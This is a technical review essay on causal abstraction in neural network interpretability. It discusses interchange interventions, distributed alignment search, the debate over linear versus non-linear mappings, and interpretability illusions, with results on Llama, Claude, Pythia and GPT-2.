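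They also applied the method to the first layer of an untrained model of the same design. It reached scores of up to 0.69, depending on which word's activations it searched, but these scores fell to zero in the transfer tests. The transfer results are thus better evidence than the high scores alone. Together, the two kinds of result support the claim that Alpaca compares a price with each limit and uses the results to answer. The claim covers prices below 10 dollars with limits 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower or wider ranges.

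### Predicting when a model will be wrong

If a high-level variable is a step toward the right answer, checking that step should help predict mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, using five tasks. One was a version of the price task, and another required the model to complete a sentence with whichever of two names had appeared only once.

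Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, can be used on the price task to estimate whether the network's answer to a new prompt is correct, such as one that gives prices in lira instead of dollars. We copy the activations that should hold the result of the price comparison from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the network answers correctly. If the outputs usually change as the high-level model predicts, the network probably made the comparison properly on the new prompt too, so its answer is probably right.

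The researchers compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) and with probes trained to recognize correct answers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Price task: familiar prompts | Price task: new currency format | Names task: familiar prompts | Names task: new language |
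|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Probe on the causal variable | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both probes beat the simulation on familiar price prompts but did much worse when the currency format changed. In the new format, the probe on the causal variable was only slightly better than the other probe, so finding the right variable wasn't enough by itself. Testing the variable's effects also helped.

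Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests with unfamiliar prompts. It did worse than using the model's confidence on longer prompts in an instruction-following task, scoring 0.86 against 0.93. It also had only a small advantage on multiple-choice exam questions, where the researchers know much less about how the model finds its answers.

Directions with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but not as the IIA approached 1. Some directions in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. A variable can therefore be a cause of the answer even when the error arises at a different step.

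These results support the claim that the variables remain causes of correct answers when the wording, language or format changes but the underlying task stays the same. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, unlike the mix a user would meet.

### Comparing ways to find the variable

Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a hypothesis about what to look for. It learns a long list of features and rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. When people say that a concept inside a language model caused an output, they often mean a feature of this kind.

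*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares such methods on four tasks and five models. In the part on causal variables, a method must locate a variable and separate it from the other activations. The benchmark then swaps the variable and checks whether the output changes as it should. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons.

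DAS had an advantage because it trains on examples of the result being tested. But the comparison still suggests that a feature can look meaningful to people without being a good place to intervene. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions did substantially better in a competition based on the benchmark. These methods can match a variable with curved patterns of activations that no rotation would isolate, so it becomes more urgent to decide which kinds of mapping to allow.

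Researchers also use DAS to study how particular models work. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the days of the week. Correct answers alone couldn't support this claim, because other methods of calculation would give the same answers.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported many interventions on Claude models, which tested whether concepts that a model never mentions can be steps in its reasoning. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might first infer that the animal is a spider.

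Their method finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. To find it, the researchers make a small change to the activations in one layer and calculate how much it raises the chance that the model will say the word, now or later. They average this over a thousand ordinary prompts. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measure how strongly the activations point in each of the two directions, swap the two numbers and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

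After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8". Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, such a swap produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These swaps differ from the usual interchange interventions because the new value doesn't come from a run on another input. The network might never produce the resulting activations by itself. But the directions weren't fitted to make the swaps succeed on these questions, as they would have been with DAS.

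To check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the "8" direction, the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

The same replacement can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in another way or calculates with directions other than those for number words.

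Another experiment compared what the activations contain with which parts of them affect the answer. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged the activations over prompts that implied it. They computed this average without using their word directions, then split it into a part built from a few word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it gave the predicted answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when they also held the concept's word directions fixed.

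Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

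The researchers could read "Spanish" from the activations about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe would have found no difference between them. The swaps support the claim that this state causes the model's answers to questions about the language, but not that it causes the model to write in Spanish, so something else in the activations must cause that.

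## Which mappings from activations to high-level variables should count

Most of the experiments on trained networks used linear mappings, which can rotate a network's activations without bending them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require mappings to be linear, but if researchers may use any mapping, the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm may mean very little.

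### Rocks that run programs

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that computation becomes trivial if a physical system only needs states that can be matched to those of the computation. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, while a rock warms up in the sun. The rock's physical state is slightly different every second. Call the first four states r1 to r4. If r1 and r3 count as A, and r2 and r4 count as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B like the machine. The same method works for any other sequence. In 1992 John Searle similarly argued that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

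The rock passes easily because the mapping only has to fit what actually happened and because each state of the machine is a single label with no parts. David Chalmers's reply changes both conditions. A program also determines what would have happened from a different starting state, which the mapping for the rock doesn't cover. Chalmers also described computations as having states with several parts, each of which needs its own part of the physical object. To run the three-gate circuit, a rock would need separate parts for B1, B2 and C, and changing the part for B1 would have to affect the part for C as the circuit specifies.

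Causal abstraction includes both requirements, but they rule out the rock only if we can't choose its "parts" however we like. If the mapping is flexible enough, we can construct variables with whatever causal relations we want.

### Does this circuit compare the second pair?

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows how this can happen. It stores whether the first pair matches (D1) and the final answer (D2), which the output C copies. No gate compares the second pair, but D1 and D2 are equal exactly when that pair matches.

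| First pair, second pair | D1 | D2 | Are D1 and D2 equal? | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches, matches | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| matches, differs | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| differs, matches | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| differs, differs | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |

This is why the recipe fits if we let B1 be D1 and let B2 be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal.

Suppose the input is (1,1,0,0). D1 and D2 are both 1, so B1 and B2 are both 1. We set B1 to 0, leave B2 at 1 and translate back. D1 must now be 0, and D2 must equal D1, so D2 must also be 0. C copies D2, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no", as the recipe predicts.

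However, C depends only on D2, and D2 is 0 because we set it to 0. We chose 0 because we worked out, while translating back, that a first comparison of 0 and a second comparison of 1 don't agree. This check is the last step of the recipe, and the mapping performed it instead of the circuit. Every other intervention on B1 or B2 works the same way.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the recipe, but it is more natural to say that the circuit doesn't compare the second pair. D1 and D2 together carry information about that pair, but nothing in the circuit combines them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that two models can agree under corresponding interventions without this agreement showing where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

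### Any algorithm in any network

A similar trick works for almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task there is a mapping with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. They make five assumptions:

- We could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
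- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never completely discards information about its input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would make the network give each possible answer.
- The network is big enough to have a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

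The proof builds the mapping one layer at a time:

1. List the states that a layer can be in before anyone intervenes on it. There are far more real numbers than entries in any list, so we can translate the layer into new coordinates in which every single coordinate has a different value for each state.
2. Each coordinate now identifies the whole state. We can assign a coordinate to B1, say, and look up the value that B1 should have in that state. A spare coordinate keeps a record of everything else.
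3. Swapping one coordinate between two runs usually produces a combination that no ordinary run produces. We are therefore free to decide which activations it translates back to.
4. We work out the algorithm's answer for that combination and choose unused activations that make the network give this answer. We never run out, because a tiny change to such activations leaves the answer the same, so there are always more of them than there are combinations.

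As in the odd circuit, the mapping works out the right answer and then writes activations that produce it.

The small network violates the second assumption, because h1 and h2 are both 0 whether the first pair is (0,0) or (1,1). Consider an algorithm that stores x1 and does everything else in one later step. If we copy x1 from a run on (1,1,0,0) into a run on (0,0,0,0), this algorithm predicts "no", because the first pair now differs. If we copy it from another run on (0,0,0,0), the algorithm predicts "yes". But the first layer has the same activations in both source runs, so under any mapping the two swaps are identical, and the network's output must contradict one of the predictions. When a network discards information, we can therefore rule out some algorithms without restricting the mapping.

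Larger networks may rarely discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers, the type of network used in current language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of mapping: groups of single units, linear mappings, and non-linear mappings made from neural networks whose steps can be exactly reversed.

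They first repeated the same-or-different experiment. With linear mappings, the model that compares both pairs again fitted the first layer well and the third layer badly. With non-linear mappings, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex mappings scored over 80 percent even on untrained networks with random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable between input and output, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear mappings reached an IIA of 100 percent on models of every size before training, when the models' weights were random.

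The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results don't follow from it. Causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes, and an untrained Pythia model fails this requirement whatever its IIA is. A researcher could therefore catch this mistake by checking the network's outputs without interventions.

That check doesn't help when two algorithms both solve the task. Another of the tasks had three pairs of objects, and the right answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then whether either check succeeded. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, then whether both checks succeeded. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm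 in its second layer and another network to use the second, so they knew which was the right description. These are the approximate scores for that layer:

| Mapping | IIA for the algorithm the network was trained to use | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, first network | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Linear, second network | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Non-linear, either network | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear mappings identified the right algorithm in both cases, and non-linear ones couldn't tell the two apart.

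Geiger and colleagues describe these experiments differently. In a revised version of their paper, which cites work from 2026, they respond to the theorem and say that Sutter and colleagues found the mappings "strikingly difficult" to identify, even with reversible networks. They don't name an experiment, but this description fits only some of the results. It best fits those for an algorithm that solves the same-or-different task by storing the first object and doing everything else in one step. The algorithm's IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of mapping. A non-linear mapping trained on 1.28 million examples didn't get above 55 percent even on those examples, though one trained on 1,000 reached 99 percent on its training examples, presumably by memorizing them.

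The theorem's second assumption seems to hold for that network, but only just. No two of 1.28 million inputs produced identical activations, but in the third layer the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs that agreed on both comparisons, compared with about 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on a comparison. The network keeps some information about the objects, but a mapping has to magnify it enormously to use it. "Strikingly difficult" is therefore fair for this algorithm, but not for the one that compares both pairs or for most of the Pythia experiments.

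### Should only linear mappings count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, as distributed alignment search does. The second layer of the small network shows what this would prevent. The activation g3 records whether the first pair matches, but it had an IIA of only 62.5 percent as a candidate for B1, because g1 and g2 already hold the result of comparing the pairs and don't change when we swap g3. Here is a non-linear translation that raises the score to 100 percent:

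- u1 = g1 − ReLU(g3 − g4)
- u2 = g2 − ReLU(g4 − g3)
- u3 = g3
- u4 = g4

The mapping loses no information, since we can recover g1 and g2 by adding the ReLU terms back. In ordinary runs, u1 and u2 are 0. If we swap u3 and translate back, g1 and g2 take the values they would have had if the network had compared the new g3 with g4, so the answer is always right. But the two ReLU terms perform the same comparison as the network's second layer, so the mapping itself repeats the comparison with the new value and overwrites the old result.

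No linear mapping can do this. After the second layer, the network only adds up weighted activations and answers "no" if the total is above 0. With a linear mapping, the total after a swap is a contribution from the part we copied in plus a contribution from the part we left alone. Call the first contribution p₁ if the copied first pair matches and p₀ if it differs, and the second q₁ if the base input's second pair matches and q₀ if it differs. To get the right answers we need:

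- p₁ + q₁ ≤ 0 and p₀ + q₀ ≤ 0, for "yes"
- p₁ + q₀ > 0 and p₀ + q₁ > 0, for "no"

The first line implies that the four numbers add up to 0 or less, and the second that they add up to more than 0, so no linear mapping can satisfy both. The same reasoning shows that no linear mapping turns the odd circuit into the recipe.

This is a good reason to prefer linear mappings when we are looking for a step like "check whether the two results agree", because a linear mapping can't carry out that step itself. It's a weaker reason when the step is linear, like addition. Sutter and colleagues were also inclined to favor linear mappings. As the largest Pythia model learned the names task, the linear scores rose roughly in line with its accuracy, while the best non-linear scores were almost perfect from the start. They say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also say that linear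 mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the linear mappings may have learned some of the task too.

Another argument for linear mappings is that each unit in a network starts by taking a weighted sum, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction.

The main argument against the restriction is that it could miss variables that a network uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a series of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the series as a size. If a symbol appeared twice, both copies were stored along the same line, and no rotation can separate them.

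Whether a representation is linear can depend on which high-level variable we look for. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on games of Othello represented the board non-linearly, but Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation when they looked for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Franklin-Hall's problem about the choice of variables therefore arises here too.

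Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, which Sutter and colleagues list as evidence of non-linear representations. But a circle lies in a plane, and a linear mapping can pick out a plane, so a swap could still replace Monday with Thursday. Geiger and colleagues describe the days of the week as having a linear representation with more than one dimension, and say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Still, they cite 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues as a sign that researchers will have to deal with more complicated shapes.

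*Parasite Features* (2026) cites further work from 2026 on such shapes and recommends more expressive mappings when simple ones fail. But its experiments show that even linear mappings can be too permissive, because they can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. The danger grows with more expressive mappings. In one case, such a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

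### Natural mappings and simple ones

Some philosophers would exclude strange mappings because they aren't natural. This seems right about the mappings in the theorem, but it requires a test for naturalness, and Franklin-Hall's critics had the same problem with natural properties. Geiger and colleagues add that the test would have to come from outside interventionism. If causal explanation is only about control and what-if questions, even a very strange mapping provides everything required, including the ability to change one high-level variable without changing the others.

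They even suggest reading the theorem as good news, because its proof shows how to control a network through any algorithm we like. It's not clear how useful this control is. To use the method, we must already know the algorithm's answer and which activations would make the network output it. Someone who knew that much could produce the answer without using the algorithm's intermediate variables.

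Simplicity is easier to measure, for example by counting the layers in a reversible network. It also seems to track whether a model has learned the task. A mapping with eight layers fitted the largest Pythia model almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Mappings with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training.

The difficulty is deciding how simple the mapping must be. Researchers who use probes had the same problem, since a complex probe may learn to compute a variable that the network doesn't use. They proposed various ways to penalize complexity but never settled on one. A fixed limit on complexity wouldn't work for small tasks anyway. The translation of the odd circuit needs only one extra gate, and the one for g3 needs only two ReLUs, yet each can carry out the missing step. A better test would be whether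 the mapping could perform the high-level step by itself.

### Would a theory of representation help?

Another proposal is to decide first what a system's internal states represent, and then allow only mappings that respect this. It follows Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for an internal state to represent something, such as the second pair matching:

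- The state carries information about whether the second pair matches.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The state could be wrong, so that it indicated a match when there was none.

In the odd circuit, D1 and D2 together meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on what counts as using the information. If it's enough that intervening on the translated variable changes the answer as the recipe predicts, the circuit uses the information. If some later part has to respond to whether D1 and D2 are equal, the circuit doesn't use it, because C responds only to D2.

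The stricter reading gives the more plausible result, but it may be too strict for distributed representations, where no single unit responds to a variable on its own. The looser reading can't restrict the mappings, because it takes for granted the intervention we were trying to assess. Many philosophers also think that an internal state gets its content at least partly from its causal role. If they are right, we have to know which algorithm a network uses before we can say what its states represent, so we can't use a theory of representation to work out which algorithm it is.

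### Testing a mapping on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation and ask for more than implementation from an explanation. A good explanation should help predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training.

They imagine a child who has learned the same-or-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and then has to do it with arrows that point up or down in place of the faces. If she compares the two objects in each pair and then compares the results, she only needs to see whether the arrows point the same way, and the rest works as before. If she instead gets the answer from all four objects in a single step, as the odd circuit does, we have no such reason to expect her to succeed. So the two circuits lead to different expectations, even though we can translate one into the other.

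Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on the names task, using sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. On the untrained Pythia model, even complex mappings had low IIA. On the trained model, non-linear mappings still had perfect IIA and linear ones did reasonably well. The mappings for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names. This test separated the two models much better than the original scores, and the result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that causal variables help predict a model's errors on unfamiliar prompts.

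But new inputs can still be an easy test. In the same-or-different task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so practically every test used new objects, and complex mappings still scored over 80 percent on untrained networks. The three-pair task also used new test inputs, and both algorithms passed. A mapping has to work on inputs that differ from its training inputs in some way that matters, such as new names or a new currency format, and researchers have to guess which differences matter.

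If a mapping stops working when arrows replace faces, it may have been wrong all along, or the network may compare faces as we thought but handle arrows differently. In the second case, Geiger and colleagues would say that the variable represents sameness only within a limited domain.

Their division between implementation and explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to identify causes. On the permissive definition, B2 is a cause of the odd circuit's answer because setting B2 changes the answer. Almost any variable in any correct algorithm would then be a cause in almost any network that solves the task. People who say that a concept inside a model caused its output surely mean more than this.

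### When two algorithms both pass

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that there is more than one mapping between a fixed network and a fixed high-level model.

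The small network shows both kinds of ambiguity. The recipe fits its first layer directly and its second layer through the non-linear translation. The odd circuit also fits the first layer, through a linear mapping. Let D1 be 1 when h1 − h2 is 0, which happens exactly when the first pair matches. Let D2 be 1 when the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4 are equal. The second layer receives h1 and h2 only as a sum, so copying their difference from another run never changes the answer. Copying both sums always gives the other run's answer. The odd circuit predicts both results, so its IIA is 100 percent, the same as the recipe's.

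Changing whether the first pair matches changes the answer in the recipe but not in the odd circuit. Each model is correct about the change its own mapping describes, because the two units record whether the first pair matches in both their difference and their sum, but only the sum affects the answer. Someone who tested only the odd circuit might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the first comparison. A successful swap can show that a state which records the comparison affects the answer. To show that the comparison has no effect, we would also have to check every other place where the network might record it.

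We can see how both models fit in this case because the mappings are simple and the network is tiny. But the non-linear mappings for the three-pair task give a perfect score to an algorithm that the network was not trained to use, and it is hard to tell from the mapping which steps the network carries out and which the mapping adds. If that were our only evidence, we could claim that the network gives the same answer as both algorithms for each input, but not that "the first two pairs both match" is an intermediate cause of the answer and "the first or third pair matches" is not.

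Anyone making a high-level causal claim should therefore state what kind of mapping it relies on, and report the scores that the same kind of mapping gives for rival algorithms and for untrained networks. A rival algorithm's high score doesn't undermine the claim if we can explain why both algorithms fit, as we can with the difference and the sum.

Even with a linear mapping, an intervention can put the network in a state it could never reach by itself. If we copy a difference of 1 into a run of the small network on (0,0,0,0), h1 becomes 0.5 and h2 becomes −0.5, but a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number. Part of the evidence for the odd circuit therefore comes from an unreachable state.

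## Whether interventions on activations show what happens in ordinary use

When a swap leaves a ReLU unit at −0.5, the network's answer is a real effect of the intervention. But the experiment shows only what this state could cause, which may not be what causes the network's answers in ordinary use.

Interventions can put a network in a state it never enters in ordinary use, which can mislead researchers who are testing a high-level model of it. They may reject a correct model because of how the network behaves in that state, or accept a wrong one because the network happens to produce the predicted answer.

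### Which states count as natural?

In the comparison network, h1 is positive only if x1 is larger than x2, and h2 only if x2 is larger than x1, so no input makes them both 1. As before, setting both to 1 while the second pair matches gives Y = 0.02, which means "no", although the original mapping predicts "yes".

Swapping one unit at a time can create this pattern, although swapping both together never does. If we run the network on (1,0,0,0) and copy in only h2 from a run on (0,1,0,0), both units are 1, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

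This failure counts only against a broader claim that covers anything someone might write into the units. It doesn't count against the claim that B1 = 0 caused the "no" on (1,0,0,0), since the circuit is right about all sixteen inputs and every swap of the two units together. The failure is also the only reason B1 = 0 didn't pass List and Menzies's test when we measured nearness by the number of changed activations.

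The circuit can also go wrong without any intervention, when one difference is more than 199 times the other. On (200,0,1,0), for example, Y is 0.01 and the network answers "no" although both pairs differ. This state is produced by an input, but not one of the sixteen we tested, so whether a state is natural depends on which inputs we consider. No input produces (1,1), while (200,0) is impossible only if the inputs are limited to 0s and 1s.

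With a language model, it is much harder to tell whether an altered state could occur in ordinary use, because people can type anything. Researchers can compare the altered state with a sample of ordinary activations, but a state unlike any in the sample might still occur on an unusual prompt.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a device has two inputs, X1 and X2. A middle variable copies X1, the output copies the middle variable, and X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1.

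We now propose a high-level model with one input, a middle variable that copies it, and an output that copies the middle variable. We match the model's input with X2. The model gives the right output for both permitted inputs, and setting the middle variable to 0 or 1 has the same effect on the output in the device as in the model. The model therefore passes every test, even though X2 is not the input that causes the output.

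One reply is that the model hasn't failed, because it was supposed to hold only when X1 and X2 are equal, and all its predictions are correct then. We can add "provided that the inputs are equal" to the claim. No test on a limited set of inputs could establish more, because we can always imagine a second device that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on the next one.

The reply is right about predictions, but it doesn't settle the causal question, because to say that X2 caused the output is to say more than that X2 has the same value as the cause. To find out which input matters, we have to set X1 to 1 and leave X2 at 0, a combination that never occurs. The output then changes to 1, which correctly shows that X1 is the cause. A ban on unnatural states would rule out this experiment.

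In the test that showed that g3 doesn't play the role of B1, each swap that changed g3 also left the second layer in a state that no input of 0s and 1s produces, such as (0,0,1,0). So we have to ask both whether an intervention created an unnatural state and whether the network reached its answer in the way we are trying to study.

### A pathway that ordinary runs never use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a small network in which the answer to that second question can be no. The network outputs its input, x, and has three hidden units:

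- h1 = x, but the output ignores it.
- h2 = 0 on every input, though the output would respond if it changed.
- h3 = x, and the output depends on it.

The output is 2·h2 + h3. Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in a value from a run on 5.

| | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, with h3 copied from the run on 5 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
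| Run on 1, with h1 + h2 copied from the run on 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, we raise the sum of h1 and h2 from 1 to 5 and keep their difference at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The new value of h2 adds 4 to the output. The swap carries information from h1, which has no effect on the output, to the output through h2, which is always 0 in ordinary runs. The swap produces the expected output for every pair of inputs, so it has a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even though x ordinarily reaches the output only through h3.

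Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that lead to the right outputs, so it could find a direction like this one. Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2, an older language model. They used a version of the names task, in which the right answer is the name that has appeared only once, and used DAS to find a single direction that records which of the two names comes first.

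They searched a block of 3,072 units in which Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to this task. The model compresses the block's activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the block have no effect on anything later. They also searched the model's main stream of activations, to which each block adds its output.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed on average. A score above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name.

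| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that has no effect later | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole main stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the main stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole block, which puts it in a state that a real input produces, slightly strengthened the right answer. Swapping one direction and leaving the rest had a far larger effect. If the rest of the model normally learned from this block which name came first, swapping the whole block should have had a large effect too. The direction found in the main stream doesn't have this problem, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that the model really uses it.

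They also suggest that some methods of editing a model's stored facts work by activating dormant pathways. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that such edits can succeed in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence about where a model stores a fact.

### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes the researchers who introduced DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such pathways as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

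The two groups agree about most of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, DAS changed the answer as predicted in about 70 percent of cases in the main stream and 4 percent in the block. They conclude that DAS found nothing in the block, and add that a swap can remove half of a model's preference for the right name without changing its answer, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had measured the loss of preference because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so three parts that each had an effect of this size could together change it. That is a fair reason to study small effects, but this block would not have misled a researcher who relied on IIA.

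Wu and colleagues also criticize the check in the third row of the GPT-2 table, which removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and tests whether the rest still works. They apply it to h3, which everyone agrees is a good place to intervene in the three-unit network. The remaining direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5, so h3 would fail the check.

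However, this result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than the original. If we rescale it to length 1, as the usual formula for a swap requires, the hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and the output is 5. But h1 + h2 now passes as well, because the output responds to only one combination of the units and both directions reduce to that combination. Both directions fail the check without rescaling and pass with it, so the check can't distinguish them in this network.

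Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here. If we describe the hidden layer in rotated coordinates, h1 + h2 becomes the direct route, and the other two directions become a disconnected one and a dormant one. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model. The whole-block swap is better evidence than the check, because it doesn't depend on how we divide up a direction.

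Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments on stored facts, where Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model give the other run's answer, and it may not work for any other fact.

The claim that interchange interventions stay within the activations that inputs produce is less convincing. Each copied value comes from a real run, but the resulting combination of values may not occur in any run. Even the good swap in the three-unit network gives the activations (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, because h1 and h3 are equal on every input.

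### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this problem is very general. Copying single units between runs is guaranteed to produce natural states only if the natural states form a complete grid, where every value of one unit occurs with every combination of values of the others. The natural patterns of h1 and h2 are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so the grid is missing (1,1).

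If we treat h1 and h2 as one group and h3 and h4 as another, the grid is complete, because any first pair can occur with any second pair. So the usual swaps in the comparison network are safe, though they wouldn't be if every input had either two matching pairs or two differing pairs.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and DAS. With all three, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The researchers stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

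A departure from ordinary activations is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network doesn't respond to it. In the comparison network, no input of 0s and 1s produces (0.5,0.5), but replacing (1,0) with it changes nothing later in the network because the sum of h1 and h2 stays the same. The state with a unit at −0.5 is harmless for the same reason, but we couldn't use it to study what h1 does by itself.

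Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their examples, a layer receives four activations, a to d, and has three units:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network outputs "A" if the three add up to more than 0 and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural patterns. To turn a B into an A, we add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

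| Pattern | a, b, c, d | u1, u2, u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both alterations give the intended answer, so both count as successes in an accuracy score. But the first works only through u3, which is 0 in every natural run, so it provides little evidence about how the network normally recognizes an A. The second works through u1, as the first natural A does.

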